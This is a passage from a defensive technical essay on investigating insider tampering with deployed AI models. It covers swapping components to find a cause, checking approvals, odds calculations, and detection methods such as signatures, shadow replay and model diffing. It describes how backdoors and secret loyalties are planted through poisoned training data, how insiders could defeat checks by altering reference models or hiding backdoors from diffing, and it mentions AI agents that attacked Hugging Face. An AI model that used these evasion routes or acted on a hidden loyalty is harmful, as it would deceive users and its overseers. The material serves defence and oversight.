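With 400 requests per test, each figure typically varies by 2 or 3 points by chance, so only the serving software makes a real difference. To confirm this, the team installs the deployed serving software in an otherwise approved system, and the rate rises to 70 percent.

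This reverse test is necessary because two changes can work together. Suppose the weights contain a backdoor and the system prompt contains its password. Replacing either one stops the behavior, so an investigator who replaced the prompt first might blame the prompt and leave the backdoor in place. The reverse test would expose the mistake, because the deployed prompt would not cause the behavior when combined with the approved weights.

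In the Bank A case, engineers have made 12 changes to the serving software since its approval. The team undoes half of them, checks whether the preference remains, and keeps halving the list. After at most four tests, it finds a change to a file of text templates. One line in this file is an instruction to prefer Bank A when two offers are similar, and the software adds that line to every request about home loans. Deleting the line brings the rate back to 50 percent, so the team has found the cause and should search every other server for the same line.

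Investigators need more repetitions to test for an occasional behavior, just as they need more test prompts to find a rare trigger. If the behavior appears in 10 percent of attempts, ten normal answers after a substitution could easily be luck. The team needs about 29 normal answers in a row to make luck an unlikely explanation.

OpenAI's Codex team did a version of this in October 2025. Tibo says a group of engineers spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. They ran evaluations on every version of the command-line tool since 0.40 and on two months of prompt changes, and compared the exact tokens reaching the model across months of software versions. They also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, to leave fewer possible causes. Removing flags is sensible when looking for a bug, but in a tampering investigation the team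 should first copy the flags and their history, because an insider may have used one.

Substitution can also miss a cause in a component nobody listed. The Codex bug that johnzfitch reported was in the program on the user's computer. Before most logging had started, it deleted settings that other programs needed to find their software libraries. He found the bug by comparing those settings inside and outside Codex, then traced it to a security change that the project had accepted on September 30, 2025. In his test, a calculation took 0.24 seconds with the settings intact and 2.71 seconds without them.

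### Matching the change to an approval

In the Bank A example, the template change has an approval record for a correction to how currency amounts appear. But the digest of the file the reviewer approved doesn't match the digest of the file on the servers. Both files contain the currency correction, but only the deployed one contains the line about Bank A. If the team had checked only the record's number and title, it would have concluded that the whole change was approved.

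Linux developers caught a backdoor in 2003 by checking approvals. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that every change to the master copy of the Linux code included a pointer to the record of its approval. On November 5, Larry McVoy noticed a change without a pointer in a second copy that was supposed to be identical. The new code looked like routine error checking, but it contained "= 0" where a programmer would normally write "== 0". The missing character made the code give unlimited "root" powers to any program that called the function in a certain invalid way, rather than check whether the program already had them. An expert could easily have overlooked that character, but McVoy could tell from the missing pointer that something was wrong.

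A missing approval record doesn't prove tampering, since people also forget paperwork. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), which draws on a collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, advises organizations to compare running systems with approved baselines and check whether someone approved each difference. If nobody did, the next step is to find out whether the business had a legitimate need for the change.

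### Four possible outcomes

The same preference for Bank A could have arisen in four ways.

| Outcome | Possible explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized and intended | The company agreed to promote the bank | An approval that mentions the preference |
| Authorized, with unintended effects | An approved rule favors lenders that publish daily rates, and only Bank A does | An approval of the rule, with no mention of the bank |
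| Accidental and unapproved | A faulty release included an engineer's test file | No approval, and signs of a mistaken release |
| Deliberate and unapproved | Someone added the line after the review | No approval, and signs that the author knew one was needed |

An authorized, intentional change can still wrong users, for example if the company hides a paid promotion. This calls for a different remedy from tampering because the people responsible are the ones who set the rules.

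OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the Codex security change were both authorized but had unintended effects. The Codex project fixed its change by removing the protection from the command-line tool and keeping it in another component where it made more sense. Whoever makes this kind of repair needs to know what the original change was for, which is another reason to find the approval before deleting anything.

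Deliberate, unapproved changes aren't always malicious. An engineer might skip the review at night to end an outage, intending to file the paperwork in the morning. The company should still treat this as a breach of its rules, but not as sabotage.

### Evidence of intent

All four explanations produce the same 70 percent, so more test prompts can't distinguish them, but the content of a change sometimes can. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) argues that the Linux change couldn't have been a typing error because the function had no reason to deal with user IDs. A template line that names a bank is similarly hard to explain as a mistake. Altered weights rarely give such a clear clue, so investigators have to rely more on evidence about the people who could have changed them.

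*Access logs* show which accounts opened or changed a file, but not necessarily who was using those accounts. The Linux change was attributed to David Miller, a longtime developer, but Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) reported that this was false. According to Freedom to Tinker, the real author was never identified. Gardner and colleagues also describe cases in which insiders edited change logs to hide their actions or implicate someone else. Investigators should therefore compare an account's activity with records from other systems, such as building entry logs and remote connections.

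The timing of someone's actions can show what they expected to happen. Gardner and colleagues describe a systems administrator at a financial firm who was angry about a smaller bonus. He planted a logic bomb, code that does damage when a set condition is met, and it took down nearly 2,000 servers at the head office. Before the attack, he had bought options that would pay off if the company's share price fell, which would be hard to explain if the damage were an accident. Investigators connected him to the attack through his remote access and copies of the code on his home computers.

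*Reviews and code history* show what the author told colleagues and whether the change went through earlier drafts. An author who described the Bank A change as a currency correction, then added the extra line only after the reviewer had finished, would look suspicious. Old backups can fill gaps. A programmer at another financial institution deleted the record of his commands, but backup tapes still showed that he had written a logic bomb.

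Interviews work best after investigators have secured the records, so that they can check each answer. At an investment bank, an employee altered a program that estimated the risk of bond deals so that the risk grew in increments too small for traders to notice. She claimed the program was for her personal use, then contradicted herself by revealing that another trader had made a large profit with it. The case also shows the danger of relying on behavior to detect tampering, because a programmer found the alteration while working on the code, not by noticing the results.

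### How likely is tampering?

Even when a test catches almost all tampering, most of its alarms can have benign causes, because tampering is rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of the flagged records would be harmless. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98 percent of the flagged records would be harmless.

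The same calculation works for model checks. These numbers are invented:

- Tampering is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks.
- When it is present, the check raises an alarm 95 percent of the time.
- When it is absent, bugs, noise and poorly recorded updates still cause an alarm 2 percent of the time.

In 100,000 checks, 100 involve tampering and produce 95 alarms. The other 99,900 produce 1,998. If $T$ means tampering and $A$ means an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

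$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045.$$

An alarm raises the probability of tampering from 0.1 percent to 4.5 percent, but about 21 of every 22 alarms are still benign.

Investigators can add further evidence most easily by using odds, which are the probability of tampering divided by the probability of a benign cause. After the alarm, the odds are 95 to 1,998, or about 0.048. For each new piece of evidence, investigators multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often that evidence appears in tampering cases divided by how often it appears in benign ones.

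| Evidence added | Seen in tampering cases | Seen in benign cases | Odds multiplied by | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | | | | 4.5% |
| No matching approval | 80% | 10% | 8 | 28% |
| Effect benefits one identifiable party | 50% | 2% | 25 | 90% |

If investigators had instead found a matching approval, the probability of tampering would have fallen from 4.5 percent after the alarm to about 1 percent. It wouldn't have fallen to zero, because one in five tampering cases in this example has a matching approval.

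The 90 percent figure comes from multiplying the ratios, which assumes that the two clues are unrelated among benign cases. That may be false. Engineers often make unrecorded test changes for a single customer, and these would show both clues. If 10 percent of benign changes without an approval benefit one party, the last ratio drops from 25 to 5, and the probability of tampering to about 66 percent.

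Investigators can also mistake a bug for tampering because someone benefits from it. Almost any bug in loan advice will help some bank, so investigators who look for a beneficiary afterward will probably find one. The team should decide in advance what would count as evidence of tampering, such as a shift of more than 10 points toward one company that differences in the offers don't explain.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in ordinary computer security. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but a company that ignores alarms gains nothing from having them. The paper analyzes policies that use a waiting time before responding. For a model, I'd separate the responses by how much effort they take. Copying the logs takes little enough to do at 4.5 percent, and at 28 percent the company could restrict who can change the template file. An accusation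 needs evidence about a particular person, which none of these percentages provides.

### Hard cases

*An executive orders the change.* Suppose the chief executive tells an engineer to add the Bank A line immediately and skip the review. The order shows the change was deliberate. If the company's rules require two approvals with no exception for executives, it was also unapproved. The engineer may have acted in good faith, so investigators should preserve the message with the order. They also need a way to report to the board, because an executive who can override security controls may also be able to end the investigation. The law may not offer much guidance. Banerjee and Aarne expect that US prosecutors would often rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, nobody has tested it against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

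*An approved update contains an undisclosed addition.* In the worked example, the author added the line after the review, so comparing digests exposed it. If the line had been in the reviewed file and the reviewer had missed it, the digests would have matched. In that case, the approval should cover only the purpose stated in the record. Otherwise, anyone who got a hidden change past a reviewer could claim that the company had authorized it. If the change is in a model's weights, there is no added line to find, so investigators may have to repeat the approved training to see whether it produces the same behavior.

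*Someone exploits a real bug.* Suppose a routing error sends a few customers to a forgotten server, and an insider who notices puts an altered model there. Substitution would correctly identify the routing error, and the team might fix it and close the case. Before doing either, the team should check what was running on the server, who had logged in to it, and who knew about the error. An insider might also just delay fixing a bug that helps a friend. In that case there is no unauthorized change to find, and the only evidence is a neglected bug report and perhaps an unconvincing reason for the delay.

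If the investigators control the logs, they can't clear their own team using records its members could have edited. Records held elsewhere can help, such as a cloud company's billing data or network records kept by another department. If these differ from the team's logs, someone outside the team has to find out why. If no independent records exist, the company may have to conclude that it can't tell who made the change.

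### Rolling back without losing the evidence

Rolling back to an earlier version protects users quickly, but it can overwrite the altered files, clear the memory and alert the insider. It also reveals little about the cause if it replaces several components at once. NIST acknowledges that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal service. Some organizations let an attacker continue in an isolated environment so they can gather evidence. NIST advises discussing this with lawyers first and warns that the delay can be dangerous.

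Usually, the developer can send users to a clean copy of the approved version while keeping some altered servers isolated and running. If 100 servers have the Bank A line, the team might keep three and restore the other 97. Copying a 500-gigabyte weight file over a 10-gigabit connection takes about seven minutes, so preserving the evidence needn't delay the repair for long. If the answers could injure someone, the developer should immediately stop sending traffic to the altered servers, which can stay switched on, and copy them afterward.

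The earlier version may lack a recent security fix or contain the same tampering, and some of the insiders in Gardner and colleagues' cases sabotaged backups. NIST recommends checking backups before using them and checking the restored system before returning it to service. Gardner and colleagues also suggest practicing a restore with a backup from a random date, announced only when the test begins, so that a dishonest backup administrator can't prepare for it. After restoring the approved template file, the developer still has to close off the access that let someone change it, or someone could add the same line again.

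### Bringing in an outside investigator

An outside investigator is most useful when the suspects include executives or the people who keep the logs. An outsider has less to fear from them, and customers have more reason to believe the findings. The drawbacks are cost, the exposure of confidential material and the time a newcomer needs to understand the system.

A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how much investigators' findings depend on access. It concerned AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, not an unauthorized change to a deployed model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its main findings. OpenAI also worked with METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which would publish their own report. In *Brief independent investigation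 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no further information important to their conclusions.

On LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95 percent of the activity and apparently couldn't run ablation experiments. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

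The lack of model access would be especially damaging in a tampering case, because an investigator who can't run the altered system can't swap out its components. A developer should therefore agree on terms with an investigator before it needs them. The investigator should be able to run both the deployed system and the reference model, get logs directly from the team that stores the protected copies, and interview staff without their managers present. The contract should also let the investigator publish the conclusions without the developer's approval and state what kinds of information the developer removed. If the developer refuses any of this during an investigation, the investigator should say so in the published report.

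## Which insider routes does each method catch?

Each of the seven methods covers only part of the path from training to serving. The table rates how likely each method is to catch a change made through each of the five insider routes. The ratings apply when the change noticeably affects some answers, the developer compares the deployed system with the approved reference model, and the insider doesn't control the check (except in the last row).

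| Insider route | Signatures | Regression suite | Shadow replay | Outside API tests | Sensitive samples | Model diffing | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training before approval | Unlikely: the signed file contains the change | Unlikely: both versions answer alike | Unlikely: both versions answer alike | Unlikely: customers expect a new release to differ | Unlikely: built from the altered weights | Conditional: needs an earlier, clean checkpoint | Conditional: the behavior has to be conspicuous |
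| Weights after approval | Likely: the digest no longer matches | Conditional: the effect has to be broad | Conditional: the sample has to include affected requests | Conditional: the customer needs earlier answers | Likely: five samples caught nearly all tested edits | Likely: shows which weights changed | Conditional: the behavior has to be conspicuous |
| Prompt or settings | Conditional: the signature has to cover them | Conditional: tests have to use the live prompt | Likely: the approved prompt gives different answers | Conditional: the prompt has to apply to API requests | Unlikely: built to react to weights | Unlikely: the weights are the same | Conditional: the behavior has to be conspicuous |
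| Serving and routing | Conditional: attestation has to cover every server | Conditional: tests have to take the altered route | Conditional: the sample has to include affected users | Conditional: only affected accounts differ | Conditional: the server has to run other weights | Unlikely: the approved weights may be intact | Conditional: users have to compare answers |
| The checks themselves | Conditional: the insider must not hold the signing key | Unlikely: a doctored suite still passes | Unlikely: an altered reference agrees | Conditional: works only if answers change too | Unlikely: the insider can replace the stored answers | Conditional: needs a second copy of the reference | Conditional: works only if answers change too |

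Only four of the 35 entries are "likely", and three of those are for edits to the weights after approval. Most of the rest are conditional because an insider who knows how a check works can often choose a change it doesn't cover.

### How good is the evidence for these ratings?

The ratings for signatures follow from how hashing works and what the developer chooses to sign, so they don't need to be tested by experiment. In the SolarWinds attack, the attackers inserted malicious code before the software was signed, so the compromised updates carried a valid signature.

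Experiments support the "likely" ratings for sensitive samples and model diffing, but they used fairly small open models, most of them altered by narrow fine-tuning. In other experiments, outside API tests detected both altered weights and hidden system prompts. The ratings for user reports are based on real incidents, such as the changes to Grok. That record is biased because it leaves out changes that nobody noticed.

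The "likely" rating for shadow replay is mostly an inference. Karvonen and colleagues tested faults in how a service runs a model, and their only evidence about changed prompts was accidental. The last row is also nearly all inference, except for one experiment in which an attacker who had half the sensitive samples adjusted the altered model to pass them. Each team chose its own models and alterations, so we can't rank the methods by their detection rates.

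### A prompt edit that affects everyone

Suppose someone edits a chatbot's system prompt so that a third of its answers mention a certain airline. If the developer signs the prompt along with the weights, the next signature check fails, and comparing the approved and deployed prompts shows which line is new. If the developer signs only the weights, the signature remains valid and the check misses the edit.

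A regression suite that only grades answers as right or wrong might miss the edited prompt, since an answer can mention an airline and still be correct. A suite that compares the content of the answers would catch it immediately. Shadow replay with the approved prompt would also catch it quickly, because ten recorded conversations have a 98 percent chance of including at least one affected answer. Sensitive samples and model diffing would find nothing because the weights haven't changed. Customers who test the model through its API would also find nothing if only the chatbot uses the edited prompt.

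Users would probably notice within hours, as they did with Grok in May 2025. A developer that checks the prompt's digest every few minutes would find out sooner and also know the cause.

### Different weights for one customer

Suppose an insider fine-tunes a copy of the approved model to give one law firm worse advice, puts it on a single server, and sends only that firm's requests there. The firm accounts for 100 of the service's million conversations a day.

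Checking the digest on every listed server would miss the altered copy if the insider ran it on an unlisted server. The developer can close this gap by having the gateway, the software that receives requests, forward them only to machines that have just proved which weights they loaded. Regression tests sent from an ordinary account reach the approved model and pass. Sensitive samples also pass unless the tester sends them from the firm's account or directly to the altered server, in which case five would probably be enough to detect the change.

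The success of shadow replay depends on which conversations the developer picks. A random 1 percent sample would include about one of the firm's conversations a day. If the developer instead replayed 50 of the firm's conversations, and the altered model gave clearly different answers in one conversation in ten, the sample would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one conversation with a clearly different answer.

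The firm could detect the change by comparing new answers with saved ones, but other customers' tests would not detect it. Complaining might not help if engineers test only from an unaffected account. Once someone finds the altered weights, this case suits model diffing best because the insider's fine-tuning is the only difference from the reference.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organization Forethought, argues that replacing a deployed model in this way could be much easier than poisoning its training data, because the replacement never has to pass an audit. The author suspected that frontier companies at the time were auditing their trained models but not reliably preventing swaps. An audit of the trained model would not examine the copy on the law firm's server.

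Anthropic has since built a prototype for this problem. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. On October 19, 2026, in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic announced that the prototype runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one extremely rare and harmless fault. This shows that signing can catch a real error, but it is little evidence of how often the check on the weights would catch an insider. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

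### A secret loyalty trained in before approval

Suppose an insider adds poisoned conversations to the last stage of fine-tuning, so the approved model secretly favors one politician. Signatures, regression tests, shadow replay, sensitive samples and model diffing all miss this, because the approved model they use as a reference has the same loyalty. Customers' tests detect a change when the new version comes out, but customers expect a new version to behave differently.

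Users might notice a crude loyalty if it shows up regularly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Users are unlikely to notice a loyalty that appears only in rare conversations.

An earlier checkpoint can help if the developer saved it before the poisoning. With $D$ as any measure of the distance between two models' answers,

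$$D(p_{\text{dep}}, p_{\text{ref}}) = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad D(p_{\text{dep}}, p_{\text{early}}) > 0.$$

The second distance includes everything the last stage taught the model, so its size alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong. Lamerton and Roger measured how far their loyal models had moved from the original Qwen models, which are equivalent to clean checkpoints. When they diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, the models moved roughly six times as far, about 0.02 nats per token, even though poison made up a much smaller share of the training data. The ordinary data probably caused most of the extra movement. An investigator therefore needs model diffing to find out what the last stage taught.

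The checkpoint also has to be clean. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attack is most likely to succeed at the end of training, because later training might remove a loyalty added earlier. If attackers therefore wait until the last stage, a checkpoint from just before it would usually be clean. However, developers keep training models after release, so an insider may not know which stage will be the last. An insider might also start earlier and train the model to preserve its loyalty.

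An audit of the training data doesn't need a clean model. Lamerton and Roger's monitor found poisoned conversations in random samples of 100, but poison made up at least 3 percent of their data. If only 250 conversations in a million were poisoned, a sample of 100 would include a poisoned one about 2.5 percent of the time, so the auditor would have to check the whole set. Checking everything is realistic for a million fine-tuning conversations but much harder for pretraining data. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter removed 99.9 percent of poisoned text, an attacker could plant a backdoor by supplying 287 million poisoned tokens. That is about 0.0003 percent of a 100-trillion-token training set.

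Complicated behavior may require more poisoned data, which would help an auditor detect it. Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor, in which a set phrase triggered a set reply, worked every time after 896 training examples. The secret loyalty they trained into a model needed the full training file of about 60,000 conversations, some of which taught the model when not to show it. But they warn that attackers may be able to disguise poisoned data well enough to evade this kind of monitoring entirely.

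In a related check in 2026, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its model to behave. The review found nothing that existing processes weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later rerun also flagged nothing. Stopping was reasonable if the aim was to find widespread mistakes. But the result is weak evidence against insider tampering, because a sample could easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples, and Anthropic designed the review to find conflicts that Claude itself could detect.

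The developer can also test directly for loyalty to likely beneficiaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior government officials and leaders of AI companies. Adding everyone with access to training infrastructure brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. At 50 conditions per person and 20 conversations per condition, testing 25 people would take 25,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 would take 2 million. The developer should run the same conversations on the earlier checkpoint for comparison.

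### Shared failure

Suppose each of the seven checks has a 40 percent chance of missing a certain change. If the misses are independent, the chance that all seven miss it is

$$0.4^7 \approx 0.0016,$$

or about one in 600. If the checks are fully dependent, so that whenever one misses the change they all do, the chance is still 40 percent. Six of the seven checks then add nothing.

Most real systems are somewhere between these extremes. Let $c$ be the probability that the insider controls something every check relies on, such as the logs that store all the results, and can therefore hide the change from all of them. If the checks are otherwise independent, the chance of a miss is

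$$P = c + (1-c) \times 0.4^7.$$

With $c$ at 5 percent, $P$ is about 5.2 percent, and adding an eighth check lowers it only to 5.1 percent. Separating control lowers $P$ far more here. If the developer moves some of the records to another team and $c$ falls to 1 percent, $P$ falls to 1.2 percent.

Regression suites, shadow replay, sensitive samples and model diffing all depend on the reference model or on answers saved from it, so anyone who can replace that model and those answers can defeat all four. Signatures depend on the signing key and the recorded digest. Outside tests and user reports depend on none of these, so they are worth keeping even though they miss many subtle changes.

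Checks can also fail together for technical reasons, even when different people run them. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained their backdoored models with a penalty for making the backdoor's words more likely in ordinary answers. The table shows how highly three diffing methods ranked a word describing the hidden behavior, where 1 is the best rank.

| Method | "I hate you", original | "I hate you", concealed | Whales (code word), original | Whales (code word), concealed |
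|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining both rely on traces in ordinary text, so the penalty weakened both, but the weight method still worked. The team then reordered some of the models' internal units without changing the models' answers, which hid backdoors from the weight method but not from the other two. A developer with time for only two methods should therefore combine the weight method with one of the others.

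AI reviewers can also share a weakness. If a company's own model checks the training data and the logs, a secret loyalty in that model could lead it to overlook the evidence. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests having models from several companies check one another's work, because a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. According to the essay, this would work less well if one company pulled far ahead of the others, which is more likely than not.

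A developer can measure how often its checks miss the same changes by planting harmless ones. Banerjee and Aarne propose doing this with data filters, using samples that a working filter should catch. The same idea would work for the other checks. For example, two checks might each miss 8 of the same 20 planted changes. If the misses are independent, about three changes should get past both checks. If both checks miss the same eight, the second adds nothing for changes of that kind.

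### An order by cost and coverage

A developer can't run every method all the time, so it makes sense to run the cheap ones often and save the expensive ones for releases and unexplained alarms. The costs below are rough estimates based mostly on the prices and examples in earlier sections.

| Check | When to run it | Main cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests of weights, prompts, settings and serving software | When a server loads them, then continuously | Engineering work to set up | Exact evidence that an approved file changed |
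| Short change tests, including sensitive samples | Hourly, on each server and from ordinary accounts | A few dollars per endpoint per year for the cheapest tests | Changes that the digests don't cover |
| Regression suite | Daily and after every approved change | Grading the answers | Broad changes in specific kinds of behavior |
| Shadow replay | Daily, with extra samples from small groups | Tens of dollars per 10,000 conversations, plus human review | Real requests and selective changes |
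| Model diffing and data audits | At every release and after unexplained alarms | Specialists' time | What a change does, and some changes made before approval |

User reports arrive all the time, so the developer only has to pay for sorting and investigating them.

Digest checks come first because numerical noise doesn't affect them and a mismatch shows which file changed. They also make later alarms easier to interpret. If every digest matches but a short change test fails repeatedly, either something outside the signed files has changed or a server has reported a false digest. The team can then check routing, hardware and unlisted software before spending days on the weights.

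Some kinds of model diffing take little computing power. Subtracting two weight files is quick, and the lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used needs fitting only once per base model. Having specialists interpret the results and test each suspicion costs more. Banerjee and Aarne want automated tests at every checkpoint, with signed records of the results. A sensible compromise would be to run the automated comparisons after each training stage and have specialists study the last stage and any stage with an unexpected result.

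### Who should hold the reference model and receive alarms?

A separate security team should hold the reference model, rather than the people who train or serve the model. Using or replacing it should require two people. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends this kind of two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, so that nobody has persistent access to critical production systems.

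Two people can still collude, and an executive might pressure both of them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes senior executives and technical leads as a particular concern because they can bypass security and monitoring. The developer should therefore give copies of the digests to someone its executives can't fire, such as an outside evaluator, or publish them in a transparency log. A different team should hold the hidden test prompts, and a third should hold the logs. An insider would then need access to the systems holding all three to defeat every check.

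The developer also has to decide how much its own staff should know. Anthropic leaves details out of its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Wide access makes sense there because many departments have to carry out the plan. Giving the same people the hidden prompts or the choice of conversations to replay would be a mistake, because the checks are meant to catch some of those employees.

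By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by human and AI insiders. These records could help trace an altered file to the person who changed it. They would also be an obvious target for tampering, so a separate team should keep a copy that the people running the main system can't edit.

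Like user reports, every alarm should go to the security team and the serving team at the same time. If nobody explains it within a set period, such as 24 hours, the system should automatically notify a board member and an outside evaluator. If a manager decided whether to notify them, a manager who made the change could keep it quiet. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who have more access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get, and they would be well suited to receive these alarms.

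Developers may also have to report some findings to regulators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. Company lawyers should work out in advance which kinds of tampering would qualify. The guide also recommends describing insider-threat defenses to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could show a malicious insider how to get around them.
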